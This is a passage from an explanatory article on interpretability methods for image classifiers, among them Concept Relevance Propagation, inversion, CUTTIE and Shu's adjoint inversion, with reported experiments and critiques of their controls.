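| Boat | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The second channel alone detects sky perfectly, but raising only that channel by 1 also lowers the boat reading by 1. Adding sky without changing the boat reading requires raising both channels. Intervening on a single channel, as Ablation-CAM does, can therefore change several concepts at once.

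Doumanoglou and colleagues use both directions to draw a separate map for each concept. The value at each position is the concept's strength there multiplied by a coefficient for how the concept affects the class, which they calculate from the class's weight vector and the encoding direction. Suppose the class "harbour" has weights of 0.5 and 1, and the coefficient is the inner product of these weights with the encoding direction. The coefficient is then 1.5 for sky and 0.5 for a boat. In the patch with both, sky contributes 3.0 and the boat 1.5, which add up to the patch's CAM value of 4.5. The two channels contribute 2.5 and 2.0, which also add up to 4.5, but neither number matches the contribution of a concept.

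The right directions are hard to find because nobody knows in advance which concepts a network uses. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn directions from unlabelled pictures by grouping similar activations. Their method could recover the correct directions in synthetic data, where these were known. In real networks, the directions it found were often easier to interpret than those from two standard methods for splitting up activations. This supports the idea that directions can be better units than channels, although it doesn't show that every concept has a direction.

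Their concept maps are still heatmaps, with one number per position. The name "sky" comes later, when a program compares each detector's output with pictures in which people have labelled the sky, boats and other things. If a network relies on something nobody has labelled, the map can show where it is without identifying it.

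## Which methods do show a single channel as an image, and what do they find?

To show a channel as an image, a program has to get from the channel's grid of activations back to three colour planes. The methods below return quite different things.

| Method | What it returns | Does it depend on the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Colour image of the pattern behind one activation | Yes |
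| Feature visualisation | Synthetic colour image that excites the channel | No, or only as a starting point |
| Inversion | The photograph, rebuilt from all channels of a layer | Yes |
| Concept Relevance Propagation | Heatmap for one channel, with example photographs | Yes, apart from the examples |
| Adjoint inversion | Colour image for one channel | Yes |

### Deconvolution, feature visualisation and inversion

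Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to trace single activations back to the pixels. Their method keeps one activation, sets all others in the layer to zero and works back through the network. It applies each filter in reverse, sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, and at each max pooling step returns the value to the position of the original maximum. The result is a colour image of the pattern that led to the activation. Guided backpropagation uses nearly the same rules, and its images kept the photograph's edges even after testers randomised all the network's weights. A sharp deconvolution image is therefore weak evidence of what a channel represents unless the image changes when the weights are randomised.

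Feature visualisation changes the pixels of an image step by step to raise a channel's activation, usually starting from noise. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that these synthetic images can suggest which pattern activates a channel, but not whether the network used that channel for a particular prediction.

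Satkiewicz and colleagues took ten such steps from a photograph towards a chosen class. With ordinary gradients, the changes looked mostly like noise. They then softened the backward pass so that a ReLU that was only just switched off still let part of the signal through, and recognisable parts of the target class appeared. For "ostrich", the program added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. Such an image shows what would raise the score, not what the network detected in the photograph. The tests covered class scores, not single channels.

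Inversion means trying to recover a photograph from a layer's activations. According to *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025), an early version adjusted an image's pixels until its activations matched the photograph's, which was slow. A later version trained a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the photograph in a single pass. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained such a decoder for vision transformers on 115,000 photographs.

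A good reconstruction shows that the layer as a whole has kept the information, but it doesn't show what any one channel contributes. Setting all other channels to zero before decoding might not show this either, because the decoder wasn't trained on such inputs and might fill the gaps with whatever is typical of photographs.

An experiment by Allakhverdov and colleagues also suggests that a single channel is the wrong unit for some features. They swapped red and blue in the rebuilt picture by applying the same rotation to the 768 numbers at every grid position. A rotation generally mixes many channels, so these networks seem to spread colour across channels.

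### Concept Relevance Propagation

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) builds on an older method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels. It starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit i contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total $z_j$ of unit j in the next layer, it receives the same share of that unit's relevance $R_j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

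In the earlier example of a striped cat, the tiger cat score of 3.10 was the sum of 1.2 from the ears channel, 2.0 from stripes and −0.1 from jowls. These numbers are the three channels' relevance. If two units in the layer before had contributed 0.6 and 0.2 to the ears channel's value of 0.8, they would receive 0.9 and 0.3 of its relevance, which add up to 1.2. The program repeats this division layer by layer down to the pixels.

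CRP adds one operation, which sets the relevance of all channels at a chosen layer to zero except the ones the user wants to examine. The program then continues as before. If it keeps only the ears channel, the heatmap shows which pixels account for that channel's relevance of 1.2. Each channel or group of channels requires only one backward pass. Because each step divides relevance in fixed proportions, the separate heatmaps for ears, stripes and jowls add up to the ordinary heatmap for the class.

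A CRP map is much finer than the channel's own 7 by 7 grid because the relevance passes through the weights of all earlier layers. Two channels with identical grids can have different CRP maps, for example if one depends on the edges of stripes and the other on the orange fur between them. But the map still has only one number per pixel, so it shows which pixels the channel used but doesn't produce a picture of what it detected there.

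To show what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues add example photographs, choosing those in which the channel has the most relevance for a class. They then use each example's CRP map to hide everything the channel did not use. The usual method is to choose the photographs that activate the channel most strongly, but a strong activation may hardly affect the prediction.

For a picture of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. CRP separated several channels there and elsewhere on the bird. The visible parts of the examples for one channel were all red, and those for another were all black or brown eyes. Two more channels responded to the dotted plumage, which mattered most for this prediction. The fox example lacked this kind of information, because the heatmap highlighted the same ears whether the classifier used their size or their colour.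 If the examples for a channel showed pale ears of all sizes, colour would be the better guess. It would still be a guess, because a person names the feature, and the examples can separate size from colour only if the two vary independently in the photographs.

### What CRP found in trained classifiers

A channel can have several uses. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, which a VGG-16 had classified correctly. Several channels of a late layer responded to the watermark. They switched off the 20 most relevant ones one after another and concluded that the watermark had helped the prediction but was not decisive. They then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels, number 361, and found that it helped the network recognise whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose photographs often carried similar faint lettering. But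 the channel also responded to the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Removing it to stop the network from relying on watermarks might therefore also damage its recognition of pumas.

Channels with similar activation grids can also have opposite effects. Four channels of another VGG-16 all responded to buttons and had similar activation grids on a picture of a remote control, but their CRP maps differed. Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", one for the rows of a keyboard counted against it, and the fourth hardly mattered. These effects were nearly reversed for "laptop".

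Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of pictures with the border and said whether it had influenced the prediction. Each group of 25 people saw one method. The results for three of the five methods were:

| Explanation | Noticed the influence of the border | Correctly ruled it out |
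|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

(Integrated Gradients adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns.)

CRP's lead is large and statistically significant, but the CRP group saw example photographs as well as single-channel heatmaps, so the result doesn't show which helped. The participants also knew which fault to look for, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown shortcut. They rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, and were about as confident with it as with Integrated Gradients, which barely beat chance.

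### Choosing channels by statistical test

A layer has hundreds or thousands of channels, and some will seem important by chance. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this problem with CRP scores in a model that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. The model's units detect short patterns in the DNA sequence, as image channels detect patterns in a photograph.

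The procedure, called CUTTIE, first groups units with similar scores into a tree, with the whole layer at the top and single units at the bottom. It then tests whether a group's scores contain information about the measured accessibility that the rest of the layer lacks. If they do, it tests the group's two halves. Smaller groups must pass a stricter test. In a layer of 200 units with an overall error rate of 5 percent, a group of 20 needs a p-value below 0.005, and a single unit needs one below 0.00025.

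Testing units one at a time can miss two that carry the same information, as Ablation-CAM can, but testing the pair together can find them. CUTTIE then uses CRP-style maps to show which parts of the sequence the selected units detect. Many of these parts matched known binding patterns for proteins that regulate genes. The same test could select channels in an image classifier, but it needs a separate set of labelled pictures, and its error guarantee depends on how well the underlying regressions fit.

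### Adjoint inversion step by step

Shu's adjoint inversion produces a colour image for one channel and one photograph. It uses the Jacobian, a table of gradients showing how much each output of a stage changes per small change in each input. The transposed Jacobian, or adjoint, carries a signal from the outputs back to the inputs.

Suppose a stage has two inputs and two outputs, with $y_1=2x_1+x_2$ and $y_2=x_2$, and the first output is 3. To follow only the first output back, the program sets the signal of the second to zero:

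$$J^{T}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first input receives twice as much as the second because it has twice the effect on the output. For a whole network the procedure is:

1. Run the photograph through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and store the channels of the last stage.
2. Keep the activation grid of one channel as the seed and set all other channels to zero.
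3. Apply the transposed Jacobian of the last stage, which gives a signal on the grids of the stage before.
4. Normalise each of these grids separately. The program subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset.
5. Repeat both operations for every earlier stage and for the network's first layers. The result is the channel's image $V_k$, with three colour planes.
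6. Add up the images of many channels. With weights $E_k$, each channel's share of the total activation, the sum should resemble the photograph. With the class weights $w_k^c$, it is the class image:

$$\hat X=\sum_k E_kV_k,\qquad \hat X^{c}=\sum_k w_k^cV_k$$

Without the normalisation, the result would be the gradient of half the sum of the channel's squared activations. According to Shu, this is a poor image because a stage that shrinks the grid leaves gaps in the backward pass, which can turn into a regular pattern of artefacts, and because a weak signal easily loses its shape.

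The normalisation makes a large difference. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, structural similarity to the original (where 1 means an identical image) was 0.048 for the plain gradient, 0.417 for adjoint inversion and 0.159 for a learned decoder. On photographs of cats and dogs, the decoder had the higher similarity on three of four networks. On tiny photographs enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, which method scored higher depended on the size at which Shu compared the results.

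These scores measure the sum of the channel images. They do not confirm the individual images, since many different sets of images add up to the same photograph.

### The same scene in every channel

Shu finds that the images of single deep channels keep the whole scene, including the animal, its surroundings and the general layout. The images differ in texture, colour and the energy of each region, which is the sum of its squared pixel values. This was true of strong and weak channels and of all four convolutional networks tested.

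Shu measured how much the channel images have in common by calculating the fraction of their total energy that one shared picture can explain when scaled separately for each channel. The controls included images with shuffled pixels and random signals. Shu then subtracted the average channel image from every channel and repeated the measurement.

| Photographs and network | All channel images | Strongest control | Without the average image | Strongest control |
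|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Base | 77.4% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 19.7% | 24.1% | 20.1% |

The first two columns are strong evidence that the channel images share one picture. With the average image removed, the birds show no more common structure than the strongest control, and the cats and dogs show only slightly more. So the shared picture is essentially the average image, and this measurement gives little evidence of any further organisation in the channels' differences. Shu also concludes that the evidence is strongest for the common component.

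A channel image can show a whole scene even if the channel doesn't represent one. Receptive fields in deep layers are wide enough to cover most of the photograph, and the Jacobians depend on which units that same photograph activated. Outlines can therefore enter the image during the backward pass, whatever the seed contains. One could test this by replacing the seed with random numbers or with the channel's activations for another photograph. If the scene still appeared, it would come from the backward pass and not from the channel. Shu's controls vary the corrections or scramble the finished images, but they don't change the seeds.

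Allakhverdov and colleagues provide some independent support, remarking that each channel's activation map visibly reproduces the original picture and showing four examples. But these maps are grids of activations from a different kind of network, not images projected back to the pixels, and a grid can follow the layout of a photograph without containing its details.

### Does the training put the scene there?

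Training adjusts the scales and offsets so that the sum of the channel images resembles the entire photograph. Each of the 10,000 training steps uses only eight channels, drawn at random, with stronger channels more likely to be picked. If any eight channels have to add up to the whole scene, the easiest solution may be to put the scene into every channel image.

The trained corrections apply the same scale and offset across a whole grid, so they can't draw a tree at a particular position. They can only strengthen, weaken or invert the patterns that the network's Jacobians supply. But a late layer has many grids, and the choice of which to strengthen can change the final image a lot.

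Shu's controls help to separate these effects. Shu measured how similar the rebuilt photograph was to the original and how evenly the energy of a channel image was spread, from 0 (all in one pixel) to 1 (equal everywhere). In some runs, training also penalised channel images that spread their energy widely.

| Corrections | Birds: spread | Birds: similarity | Cats and dogs: spread | Cats and dogs: similarity |
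|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.894 | 0.378 | 0.899 | 0.473 |
| No training | 0.869 | 0.014 | 0.858 | 0.068 |
| Weak penalty | 0.739 | 0.472 | 0.826 | 0.452 |
| Medium penalty | 0.595 | 0.422 | 0.532 | 0.317 |

The energy is widely spread even without training, which means training did not create the spread. But the sum hardly resembles the photograph without training, so the recognisable scene depends on the learned corrections.

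With the weak penalty, the same network produced much more concentrated channel images for the same bird photographs, and their sum became more similar to the original. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a spread of 0.894 corresponds to energy distributed evenly over about 16,000 pixels, and 0.739 to about 3,000. A measure of perceptual difference also improved. On cats and dogs, the change was smaller and the similarity fell slightly. How much of the scene each channel image contains therefore depends partly on the training objective, and the standard images are not the only good rendering of these channels.

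The normalisation has an effect of its own. Shu proves that the raw signal stays within the channel's effective receptive field, but the normalised image can go beyond it, because subtracting the mean changes every position. Suppose all of a channel's signal lies in one of four pixels. Before the learned scale and offset, the last normalisation gives:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1.73&-0.58\\-0.58&-0.58\end{pmatrix}$$

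Three pixels that received no signal now hold a quarter of the energy. This matters for measurements of energy, but it can't explain the recognisable trees or grass in a channel image, because those pixels are flat.

### How positive and negative channels cancel

Shu split the channels of ConvNeXt-Base into those with positive and those with negative weights for the correct class and made an image from each group. On the bird photographs, each image had 0.425 of its energy on the bird, and the sum of the two images had 0.722. Elsewhere, Shu reports about 0.82 for the full sum on the same network and photographs, using the predicted class instead of the correct one, but doesn't explain the difference.

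Shu puts the foreground at roughly 40 to 55 percent of the area, so the separate images hardly favour the bird at all. Shu's explanation is destructive interference, in which the shared scene cancels out and the differences between the channels remain. Each channel image consists of the shared picture B at some strength $C_k$ and a remainder $\delta_k$:

$$V_k=C_kB+\delta_k,\qquad \hat X^{c}=B\sum_k w_k^cC_k+\sum_k w_k^c\delta_k$$

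If the first sum is near zero, the scene disappears. Suppose there are two channels with weights of 1 and −1, and the animal fills the top row:

$$1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\4&4\end{pmatrix}-1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\4&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the two channel images has 52 percent of its energy on the animal. Subtracting one from the other leaves an image with 100 percent of its energy on the animal, but the total energy falls from 66 in each original to 8. Shu rescales the three images separately for display, so a viewer cannot see how weak the difference image is.

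The arithmetic is sound, but the reading of it as an account of classification is less secure, for several reasons.

Any weights that add up to zero would remove the shared picture in this example. If deep channels differ mainly in how they respond to animals, which is plausible, the weights of an unrelated class might also produce an image concentrated on the bird. Shu reports the foreground share only for the predicted or correct class. Repeating the measurement with random weights, or those of a wrong class, would show whether the concentration depends on the class.

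The normalisation can also produce part of the effect. The channel in the previous example has all of its signal at the top left. If a second channel has all of its signal at the top right, then after normalisation each has 83 percent of its energy in the top row, and their difference has 100 percent. With the top row as the foreground, the foreground share rises even though neither channel originally had any signal in the background. The published images show background details, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation, but nobody can tell from the energy shares alone how much it contributes.

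The class image has the same ambiguity as a CAM map. Adding 1 to both weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the weights in the example become 2 and 0. The class image is then twice the first channel's image, with 52 percent of its energy on the animal. Ordinary training probably keeps such shifts small, but then the shared scene must roughly cancel when averaged over all classes. The scene also cancels for the predicted class, which is a real finding but less surprising than it may seem.

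### Removing the channels that favour a region

Shu also intervened on the channels to test whether the differences between their images matter for the prediction. This test doesn't depend on how one interprets the images.

Shu chose one photograph of a Birman, a long-haired cat, and marked its tail. For each channel, Shu calculated the share of the energy in that channel's image that fell on the tail, then ranked the channels by that share. Shu used the same ranking for all Birman test photographs, setting the pooled values of more and more channels to zero without retraining the classifier, and recorded the average probability of "Birman".

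| Channels removed | Tail channels first | Random order | Tail channels last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

After Shu removed 70 percent of the channels, the probability was 0.61 if the channels most concentrated on the tail were removed first, and 0.83 if the order was random. This is the study's best evidence that the channel images contain useful information about single channels, because a ranking from one photograph predicted the effects of removing channels on other photographs.

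The experiment still covers only one breed, one region and one reference photograph. A ranking based on a patch of background would show whether the tail matters or whether any concentrated channel does. The experiment also doesn't test simpler rankings that need no image in pixel space, such as ranking channels by how strongly their own grids respond in the cells over the tail, or by their contribution to the class score. If such a ranking did as well, the rendering would have added nothing to this test.

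In another experiment, Shu removed channels from ConvNeXt-Base and trained a new final layer on the rest. With 90 percent of the channels removed, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell only from 88.2 to 87.5 percent. Shu's selection method, which favours channels that vary a lot and in different ways, did no better than a random choice at that level. With 98 percent removed, accuracy was 82.2 percent with Shu's method and 80.7 percent with a random choice. The channels are redundant, so few of them can be the only one that carries a given feature. This fits the idea that channels share content, but they would also be redundant without the kind of cancellation Shu describes.

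### The class image as a heatmap

A class image can serve as a heatmap if each pixel's brightness is set to the combined size of its three colour values. Shu compared these heatmaps with those from three CAM methods on ConvNeXt-Base. The table gives each method's overlap with the annotated animal and its score in the pointing game.

| Method | Birds: overlap | Birds: pointing | Cats and dogs: overlap | Cats and dogs: pointing |
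|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint inversion | 0.319 | 0.888 | 0.428 | 0.460 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.401 | 0.614 | 0.294 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| Score-CAM | 0.576 | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.409 |

Adjoint inversion had the best pointing scores, but Score-CAM covered the animals better. On birds, Score-CAM had an overlap of 0.576, while adjoint inversion had 0.319, the worst of the four methods. Shu's plausible explanation is that the class image emphasises edges and small parts, while CAM maps are smooth patches that fill more of the animal.

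The pointing scores for cats and dogs are surprisingly low. If the animals fill 40 to 55 percent of the area, as in Shu's energy measurements, a random pixel would land on them about as often as the best method does. Either the test used smaller target regions or another part of the procedure needs explaining.

Adjoint inversion also did best on the deletion and insertion tests, which hide or reveal pixels in the order the map ranks them. Its deletion score on birds was 0.164, where lower is better, compared with 0.409 for the best CAM method. On cats and dogs, adjoint inversion scored 0.384 and the best CAM method 0.571. Part of these large differences may come from resolution. If a map marks fine edges all over the animal, deleting pixels in its order damages the whole outline within a few steps, while a coarse CAM map removes one block at a time. An edge detector would be a useful control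 because it doesn't depend on the classifier. The comparison also lacks a random order, and Shu doesn't specify what replaced the deleted pixels.

### A vision transformer without the effect

Shu adapted the method to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and tested it on 185 photographs of cats and dogs. The trained version's images had a correlation of 0.217 with the originals, compared with 0.009 before training. They also had only about 8 percent of the originals' contrast, so Shu had to enhance them for display.

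The foreground effect was absent, as the sum of the positive and negative parts did not concentrate more strongly on the animal than the parts did. The photographs are unlikely to be the reason, because the convolutional networks had shown the effect on photographs from the same collection. The reason might be the weak reconstructions, or transformers may combine their features differently. Until the cause is known, the destructive interference account applies at most to convolutional networks.

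Even for those networks, the finding comes from a single preprint by one independent researcher. Satkiewicz and colleagues also carry signals back through a network's own operations, but they did not examine single channels or the cancellation between them. Their softened backward pass has no trained parameters, so it would be a good basis for a replication. If channel images made that way also contained the whole scene, but only with the channel's own seed, the training objective could not explain the result.
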